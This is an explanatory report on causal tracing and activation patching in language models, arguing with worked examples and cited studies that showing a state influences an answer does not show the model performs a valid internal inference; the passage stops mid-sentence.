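# Causal Tracing and Valid Step-by-Step Inference Inside Language Models

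## The two claims and the terms needed to state them

Causal tracing is a family of experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher changes one of the model's internal states while the model processes a text, then measures the effect on a later state or on the answer. If the answer changes, the altered state had some influence on it. These experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained model's internals to work out what computations it performs.

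Researchers often describe the results as reasoning, saying that the model "infers" that Dallas is in Texas and "concludes" that the capital is Austin. Taken literally, these words imply that the states are organised like the lines of an argument, with premises, an intermediate conclusion, and a final conclusion that follows from them. This is a stronger claim than one about influence alone, and stating the difference exactly requires terms from both computer science and logic.

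### From text to answer

Nearly all of the most advanced AI systems use an architecture called the transformer, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes. The system first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

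The model then works through a stack of layers, *Represented but misread* (2026) putting the usual number at several dozen. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the consequences of this design. At any depth, the residual stream is just the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. For position $t$ after $L$ layers:

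$$x_t^{(L)} = x_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $x_t^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of each layer's two components. The attention component ($a$) copies information from earlier positions to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP ($m$), processes what is already at a single position. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream works as a memory that all the layers share.

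At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of its own token, but by the last layer it holds a prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes how the model then multiplies the last vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick a next token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

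The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single pass. Reasoning that needs more steps has to go through written text, the chain of thought that a model produces before its answer. A short inference can fit inside a single pass and leave no written trace.

### The Dallas question

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

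A person who had not memorized the answer would need two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Questions like this are two-hop questions. Many papers call the intermediate step, here "Texas", the bridge entity. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model uses Texas at all, it does so in the residual stream.

The computation might go as follows. The vector at "Dallas" starts out identifying the word, and some layer adds a pattern that carries the information "Texas". Attention copies the pattern to the position of the last word, "is", where the model produces its next token. A later layer there combines the pattern with information from the word "capital" and raises the score of "Austin".

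The model may instead have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in its training text. That would be a shortcut, a way of reaching the right answer without the inference the question calls for. The output is "Austin" either way, and a model could use both inference and memorisation at once.

### What it means for a state to represent something

The model's "Texas" state is a pattern of activation said to represent Texas. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represents" and sorts the uses into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second level, the information must also be usable, meaning relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processing could read.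 At the third level, the system must actually use the information.

The philosopher Cameron Yetman asks for more still. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance; and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. The first condition has a precise form. The information that a state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ is

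$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where $H(R)$ is the average surprise in observing $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the surprise that remains once $z$ is known. If the two are unrelated, the difference is zero. In the Dallas case $R$ could be a pattern at the city's position, compared across many prompts, and $z$ the state in which the city lies.

Yetman explains the second condition with a map of Toronto. Someone who can find their way with the map can exploit its information, but someone who can only use it to mop up spilled milk cannot, even though the map is just as detailed and still affects the milk. So a map can have an effect that doesn't depend on what it represents, and presumably an activation can too.

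This report uses "internal representation" in the permissive sense, to mean a pattern of activation that carries information about something, whether or not the model uses that information. Researchers commonly detect such patterns with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to decoding in general. According to *Represented but misread*, models often represent more than they express in their answers.

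The permissive sense leaves no room for error, which matters for arguments because premises and conclusions must be able to be false. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object's location as before, so by a pure information measure nothing has gone wrong. Carrying information is therefore not enough to make a state something that can be false.

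### Valid arguments, and reasoners who follow them

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an everyday argument. Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn. She does not own a Honda. Therefore she owns a Saturn.

This argument is valid because its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. It is sound if its premises are also true. If Elizabeth owns only a bicycle, the first premise and the conclusion are false, but the argument is still valid. We can also infer little about an argument from the truth of its conclusion. If Elizabeth owns both cars, the conclusion is true, but the argument is unsound because the second premise is false.

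A counterexample to an argument is a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and finding one shows that the argument is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes one major approach on which an argument is valid if it has no counterexamples. Counterexamples can include cases that never happen.

Written out as an argument, the Dallas question looks like this:

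> Texas is the state containing Dallas.
> Austin is the capital of Texas.
> Therefore, Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The conclusion would still follow with any other city, state and capital. Without the second premise it would not, since Texas could move its capital. Logicians often fill such a gap by supplying the unstated premise. The same issue arises inside a model, where the fact about Austin may be stored in the trained weights and never appear as a separate internal state. Anyone assessing the step from "Texas" to "Austin" has to decide whether a fact stored in the weights counts as a premise.

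An argument can be valid without anyone ever having followed it. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) distinguishes reasoning, which is a procedure for changing one's view, from logical principles, which concern what implies what. A person who notices that their beliefs imply something absurd may sensibly give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. The rule of logic has no exceptions, but it does not determine which of the two the person should do.

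In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri describes two men, Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy, who both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these premises alone, each man concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the valid rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Lacy uses a rule Turri invented that permits any conclusion from any two premises, so he could just as well have concluded that the Spurs will lose. A valid argument connects the premises to the conclusion in both cases, but only Ponens followed it.

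A reasoner can also have good premises and not use them. In Turri's example, two jurors hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. One believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Only the first juror's belief is based on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it.

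### The causal claim and the inferential claim

With these terms, the two claims about the Dallas question can be put side by side.

> **The causal claim.** Changing the model's "Texas" state changes its answer.

The **inferential claim** is that the model's states represent the premises, intermediate conclusion and final conclusion of an argument, and that the model reaches each conclusion from the earlier states by a step that preserves truth.

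The causal claim is about two runs of the model on the same prompt, first unchanged and then with the "Texas" state altered. The claim is true if the model answers "Austin" in the first run and gives any other answer in the second.

The inferential claim requires much more. The name "Texas" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise. The premise is that Dallas is in Texas, and some internal state of the model, or a combination of them, has to represent that whole statement, with Dallas as the city and Texas as the state that contains it. The transition, meaning the computation that takes the model from one representation to the next, then has to lead from true premises to a true conclusion in every case, not just for Dallas. A model that names the city in a state that most often appears near the word "capital" might produce "Austin" for Texas but the wrong city for another state.

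The inferential claim can be true of a model that gives a wrong answer. For example, a model that places Dallas in Oklahoma and answers "Oklahoma City" starts from a false premise, but its inference from that premise may be valid. A model that has memorised "Austin" gives the right answer, but the claim is false of it. Neither claim requires a model to have beliefs or to understand anything. Yetman also sets aside questions of belief and understanding when arguing that language models use representations.

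If the inferential claim is true, the causal claim should normally be true too, because a conclusion the model reaches from "Texas" should change when "Texas" changes, although a parallel shortcut could keep the answer at "Austin". The truth of the causal claim doesn't create the same expectation for the inferential claim, because a state can influence an answer without supporting it.

The difference matters to anyone who has to rely on a model's unwritten reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Knowing that a state influences the model's answer helps people tell what the model is doing, but judging whether it is working as intended depends on knowing how it gets from that state to the answer.

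Knowing whether a model reasons in steps or recalls memorised answers also helps predict how it will respond to an edit. Suppose Texas moved its capital, and a developer corrected that one fact in the model. If the model first identifies a city's state and then recalls that state's capital, its answers about Dallas, El Paso and Lubbock should all change together. If it has memorised a separate answer for each city, the old answers may well remain.

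An auditor might examine a model that advises against a drug for a particular patient. The auditor finds an internal state for "kidney disease", changes it, and sees the advice change. The model may have combined the diagnosis with the fact that this drug harms damaged kidneys, or it may have learned that warnings tend to appear near the words "kidney disease". In the second case, it would also warn the next patient with kidney disease against a drug that is safe for them.

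## How causal tracing works and what its results license

The auditor who changes a model's "kidney disease" state must first choose what to change it to. Setting the state to zero, a form of ablation, removes everything the state carried, including information unrelated to kidneys. Activation patching is more selective. The auditor runs the model on a second, similar prompt and replaces the original state with the matching state from that run, so the state changes only in ways that result from the difference between the prompts.

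### An activation-patching experiment

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and favours "Paris". The researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and favours "Rome".
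3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one state, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

The researcher also needs an output metric. A common choice is the logit difference (LD), logits being the model's token scores. Here it is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda normalise it as follows:

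$$\text{patching score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch reversed half of the drop caused by the corruption. A score of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 would mean it reversed the whole drop. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

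The clean model in this example favours Paris over Rome by about 55 to 1, and the corrupted model favours Rome by about 7 to 1. The patched model favours Paris again, but by less than 3 to 1. Someone who recorded only which city was more likely would have counted this patch as a complete success.

Researchers usually repeat the patched run for many layers and positions to map where the effect is large. The map depends on the second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several alternatives for the Colosseum prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates states that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates states that deal with the language. Patching can't locate states that deal only with what the two prompts have in common. If both prompts ask for a capital and only the city differs, patching can find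 states that vary with the city, but not states that encode that the question is about capitals.

### The noise-based method of 2022

The name "causal tracing" comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They corrupted the input by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", rather than by using a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

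Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave to the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall stored facts about the subject.

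Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment, corrupting the subject either with noise or by replacing it with a similar subject. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms by putting it in conditions that never arise in ordinary text, but they call their evidence tentative and do not claim that the noise results are illusory.

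In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that few researchers still used noise. They also advised against the name "causal tracing", because some used it for the noise method and others for patching in general. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still applies the noise method, to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four models tested, the effects again cluster at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and at the answer position, mainly in attention.

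### Tracing a link between two internal states

The experiments above measure effects on the answer, but the steps of an internal argument would have to connect one internal state to another, for example "Texas" to "Austin". To test such a step, a researcher can patch the earlier state and measure the effect on the later one, using a particular neuron's activation or a probe's output. The normalised score works as before.

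Ordinary patching can show that component A affects the output C without showing how the influence travels. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements it cannot tell apart. In one, A affects C only through component B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B also receives input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because it lets a change reach only one chosen component.

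*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes the procedure in two passes. In the first, the researcher changes the sending component, freezes the components outside the chosen path at their original values, and saves the receiving component's resulting state. In the second, the researcher inserts only that saved state and reads the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses the method on a task where GPT-2 must complete a date with a later year. If a change that reaches the output only through MLP 10 alters the predicted year, MLP 10 itself matters, and later components cannot be responsible. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to hypotheses about any number of paths at once.

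Some later work omits the freezing. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, while leaving everything between them free to change. Its scores therefore include influence that passes through other components, and the paper warns that they do not establish direct communication between two heads. Depending on the study, a reported "link" may therefore mean a direct connection or influence by any route.

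### Attribution graphs

A model contains far too many pairs of states to patch each one separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates many links at once with attribution graphs, the method Anthropic used to analyze the Dallas question.

Researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features, which are units that often respond to something a person can name. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

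Because that match is poor, they build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add correction terms that make up the difference from the original MLP outputs, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. On that one prompt, the outputs then match exactly. The direct effects between features also become linear, so each one has a simple formula:

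$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target. If a "Texas" feature had activation 3 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" had weight 0.5, the edge between them would be 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

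Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last word, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

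An edge in the graph is established for the replacement model but is still a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test these hypotheses by altering features inside the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes generally match the predictions in direction and rough pattern, with some deviations.

### Restoring an answer and abolishing it

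The Eiffel Tower experiment tests whether a clean state can restore "Paris" in a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse, putting a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether "Paris" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising. Researchers often treat denoising as a test of whether a state is sufficient for the behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary, but the same component can pass one test and fail the other.

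Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components A and B both work. When both are corrupted, restoring A alone doesn't bring the answer back, but when both work, breaking A alone makes the model lose it. If instead either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back, and breaking A alone doesn't change it because B still works.

Restoring a component can be sufficient to recover the answer even when that component depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer because its saved value already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, restoring a late state that already holds "Austin" could recover the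 answer however the model had arrived at it. "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient given a value that earlier components have already computed and everything that the two prompts share.

"Necessary" also needs qualifying, because the result depends on what the researcher replaces the state with and on how the rest of the model responds. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer made another layer compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost contribution. A component that normally adds 1 to a logit difference would then seem to add only 0.3. With a complete backup, it would seem to do nothing, even though the model relied on it in the unaltered run.

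### How a patch can mislead

#### Metrics and prompts

The patching score can rise even when the patch restores none of the right information. In the worked example, the corrupted run favours Rome with a logit difference of −2. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that it scores both cities equally. The difference becomes 0, and the patching score is (0 + 2) / (4 + 2), or about 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately.

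Probabilities can mislead in a different way, because they do not change in proportion to logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference but suggest computing several metrics and checking whether the results are consistent.

How the prompt is corrupted also affects which components look important. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They found different sets of attention heads when they added noise than when they replaced tokens, whichever metric they used.

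#### States the model would never produce

Patching can produce a state that no ordinary prompt would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, a patch can combine the first coordinate of a natural state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of one at its top edge. The resulting state lies outside the disc, at distance $\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in practice with three widely used intervention methods.

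Copying a whole state avoids this problem, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it.

Departures of this kind are often harmless, because later layers may ignore them. Grant and colleagues call them "pernicious" only if they activate hidden pathways or cause changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. A hidden pathway may even produce the answer the researcher predicted.

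#### Dormant pathways

The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of a state, usually a single direction in the space of activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how this goes wrong. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (x,\, 0,\, x) \;\mapsto\; 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

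The first hidden value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The third value, which normally carries the signal, is unchanged. The output changes because the difference in the first value between the two runs activates the second value, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

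Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They patched between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders, trying to shift the model towards the wrong name. Patching one entire MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer (−8% on their scale), but patching a single learned direction within that layer shifted the model towards the wrong name (46.7%).

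They next removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the layer's output. This should have made little difference if the direction really carried the information, but the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction they had learned in the residual stream, the same test reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues have disputed how common cases like this example are in practice. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that in the tiny network, the distinction between real and dormant directions depends on the choice of coordinates. But they argue that no such simple change of coordinates would explain away the GPT-2 case.

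In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to create cases where the truth is known. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so any intervention that depended on one used the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far patched states lie from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying interventions that reached the expected answer through a planted pathway. Rejecting distant states by either measure would therefore have been a poor safeguard on this task.

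In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of this problem in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, they deliberately tried to provoke the failure by training directions while excluding the part of the state that carried the genuine signal. About 30% of the successes on a grammar task then depended on unusual activity in later layers, but this figure is not an estimate for ordinary experiments. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may understate the problem, because the test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range.

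Training can also exaggerate a direction's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the effects of learned directions with the effect of copying the whole state. In one small model, a single direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer the opposite way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input change instead of rewarding larger effects. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that a learned direction carries the concept.

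#### Replacement models with a different mechanism

Attribution graphs have a related weakness, because two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one example appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder developed a feature for that example that the original network did not have.

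*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical network whose workings were known, a cross-layer transcoder could represent a computation with several steps as a sum of single-step computations. If the same thing happened with the two-hop Dallas question, the graph could link Dallas directly to Austin even though the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A missing intermediate step in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it.

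### The claim that a clean result supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. The lowest level is association, or whether a state varies with the model's behaviour. The middle level is intervention, or whether changing the state changes the behaviour. The top level covers counterfactuals, such as whether a different state would have changed the outcome in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one.

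A successful probe belongs on the lowest rung, and activation patching on the middle one. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, patching a set of states $S$ establishes that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde{h}_S), x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The left side is the average distribution of outputs when the researcher sets those states to a chosen value, and the right side is the average without the intervention. The inequality does not show that these states are necessary or that no others could have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. They count "encodes" and "the circuit" among the phrases that can overstate the evidence, though they accept that some of this language may just be convention.

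Counterfactual claims, the top rung, are easier to test in language models than in drug trials because a researcher can rerun a prompt exactly. The researcher can therefore directly test the causal claim about Dallas for that prompt and a given replacement value. It is harder to test whether the model *needed* the state, because the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed, including any backup components. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

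Several kinds of intervention together can support more than any one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes strong evidence for a circuit as a combination in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A single patching result supports much less. If the score of 0.5 from the worked example were an average over many pairs of prompts, the claim it licensed would be this:

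> On these prompt pairs, replacing the state at this layer and position with its value from the clean run restores, on average, half of the difference in the model's preference between the two answers.

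## Why causal influence does not establish valid inference

A patching score measures how strongly one state affects another. Even a perfect score does not show that the step between them is a valid inference, as two small hypothetical systems can illustrate. The argument in this section is the report's own, except where a source is cited.

### Two systems with the same patching results

The setting comes from Pearl (2021), who describes it as a test of whether a machine can reason about causes. In it, a pavement may be wet or dry, and slippery or not, after it rains or a sprinkler runs.

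Both imaginary systems store the same two rules: if it rains, the street gets wet, and if the street is wet, it is slippery. Each system has three internal states. The first activates the second, which activates the third.

- System A receives the information that it rained. It goes from "it rained" to "the street is wet" to "the street is slippery".
- System B receives the information that the street is slippery. It goes from "the street is slippery" to "the street is wet" to "it rained".

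When a state is off, the system asserts neither the statement nor its opposite. If being off meant asserting the opposite, System A would also reason badly, since a street can be slippery without rain.

A researcher now patches the "wet" state in both systems:

| Run | System A concludes "slippery" | System B concludes "it rained" |
|---|---|---|
| First state on, no patch | Yes | Yes |
| First state off, no patch | No | No |
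| First state on, "wet" patched off | No | No |
| First state off, "wet" patched on | Yes | Yes |

The two columns are identical. In both systems the patch reverses the whole difference between the runs, so the normalised score is 1.

Only System A's argument is valid. Whenever it has rained and both rules hold, the street is slippery. A dry, freezing day when ice makes the street slippery is a counterexample to System B's argument. The premise and both rules are true, but the conclusion that it rained is false. System B commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is inferring "p" from "q" and "if p then q".

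System B's conclusion may still be a sensible guess. In a town with no ice and no sprinklers, it might never be wrong. If the system also held the rules that only wet streets are slippery and only rain wets them, its argument would be valid. The patching table would still be the same, because it contains no information about which rules the system holds.

A researcher could tell the systems apart by decoding their states, since "it rained" comes first in one and last in the other. But the patching scores don't help the researcher judge that only one direction is valid, which requires knowledge of the two rules and of ice.

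### Some tested cases and all cases

The two kinds of claim differ in their logical form. A patching result says that for some prompts $x$ in a tested set $T$, replacing a state $s$ with another value $s'$ changes the output $y$:

$$\exists x \in T:\; y(x \mid do(s := s')) \neq y(x)$$

Validity concerns every case $c$ in the set $C$ of all possible cases. If the premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are true in a case, the conclusion $K$ must be true in it as well:

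$$\forall c \in C:\; P_1(c) \wedge \dots \wedge P_n(c) \Rightarrow K(c)$$

Researchers often report an average over the tested prompts instead of a single change, but that average describes only those prompts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which a model that processes images and text receives an image of a national flag and answers questions about the country's capital. When the image showed the Canadian flag, altering the parts of the model's internal state related to the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", even though the image and question stayed the same. The quantitative analysis, which covers 40 cases and six types of question, supports the claim that such changes can redirect the answer, but it does not establish that they do so for every country or question.

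More cases of the same kind may not settle which rule a system follows. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, revive an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If one system adds and another computes quus, patching the state for one number with the state for another will have the same effects in both, as long as every number is below 57. The difference appears only with larger numbers, such as 68 and 57, for which the first system gives 125 and the second gives 5. Barman and colleagues also tested real models on addition and found that accuracy was near its maximum for numbers as long as those in the training data but collapsed for longer ones.

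The rain example shows that patching would not establish validity even if it covered every case. System B's conclusion depends on its "wet" state in every possible run, yet its argument is invalid. Patching tests whether the conclusion changes when a state changes, which does not show that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, as validity requires.

This difference is easy to miss because logicians call the premises of a valid argument "sufficient" for its conclusion, and interpretability researchers use the same word for a state that is sufficient for a behaviour. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features "sufficient" if activating it improves a model's reasoning in one language, and "necessary" if suppressing it harms reasoning in another. The paper states that neither term implies logical sufficiency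 or necessity.

### Five requirements for a valid internal argument

The inferential claim breaks down into five requirements. A system can fail any one of them and still show strong causal influence.

#### The states have the right content

For a system to make an inference, its internal states must carry the information in the premises and conclusions. Suppose a system judges from photographs whether a street is slippery, and a researcher finds a state that seems to mean "wet". In the test photographs, wet streets are dark and dry ones are pale. When the researcher switches the state off, the system stops concluding "slippery". But the state responds to dark surfaces, including fresh, dry asphalt. The state influences the conclusion, but the system has no premise about wetness.

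Labels on the features of real models can be similarly unreliable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied replacement networks such as transcoders in five families of language models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so identical sets would score 1. Averaged over layers, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. In one example, paraphrasing a sentence replaced features about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture.

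Some of this instability comes from the language models themselves. In one test, the underlying model changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word substitutions. The instability is still a reason to check a feature's label on reworded prompts before treating it as a premise.

#### The concepts form statements

Valid inference requires concepts to be combined into statements that can be true or false. Suppose a user tells a system that Rome is south of Milan and asks which city is further south. The system activates "Rome", "Milan" and "south", then answers "Rome" because that word often appeared near "south" in its training text. If a researcher replaces the state for "Rome" with the state for "Naples", the answer becomes "Naples".

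The false statement "Milan is south of Rome" would activate the same three states and produce the same answer, "Rome", even though it implies that Milan is further south. No combination of these states represents which city is south of which, so the system has no premise from which either conclusion could follow. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) draws the same distinction for human thought, between associating "unscrupulous" with "lawyer" and thinking that lawyers are unscrupulous.

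#### The transition preserves truth beyond the tested cases

A valid inference must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, even in untested cases. System B fails this requirement, and real language models can fail it in a similar way.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, start from two mechanisms that other researchers had found in language models. One picks out the name that the text has not repeated, and the other copies the words that followed that name earlier. Consider a prompt that begins "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and continues in one of two ways:

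| Second sentence | Continuation the two mechanisms predict | Is it a valid conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann had lunch." | "Sam made dinner." | Yes, by modus ponens |
| "Sam made dinner." | "Ann had lunch." | No, it affirms the consequent |

The same two mechanisms produce both conclusions. A researcher who patched them only on prompts of the first kind would see them produce valid conclusions and might think they perform logical inference.

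Chan and colleagues tested the prediction on 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They used 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most models gave the predicted continuation for most prompts of both kinds. The test measured only outputs, so it does not prove that these two mechanisms were responsible. Chan and colleagues also warn against assuming that findings about base models apply to models trained to follow instructions.

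A step may not be deductively valid even if it could never lead from truth to falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "x is water, therefore x is H₂O". If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise can't be true without the conclusion, but on most accounts this isn't enough for validity. Adding the premise that water is H₂O would make the argument valid, just as the premise about Austin completes the Dallas argument.

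#### The conclusion goes through the intermediate step

The model must reach its conclusion by way of the intermediate step, not by a separate route alongside it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats a model's answer to a question with several hops as a mixture of two routes. One follows the hops in order, and the other recalls the answer directly. For the Dallas question, the mixture is

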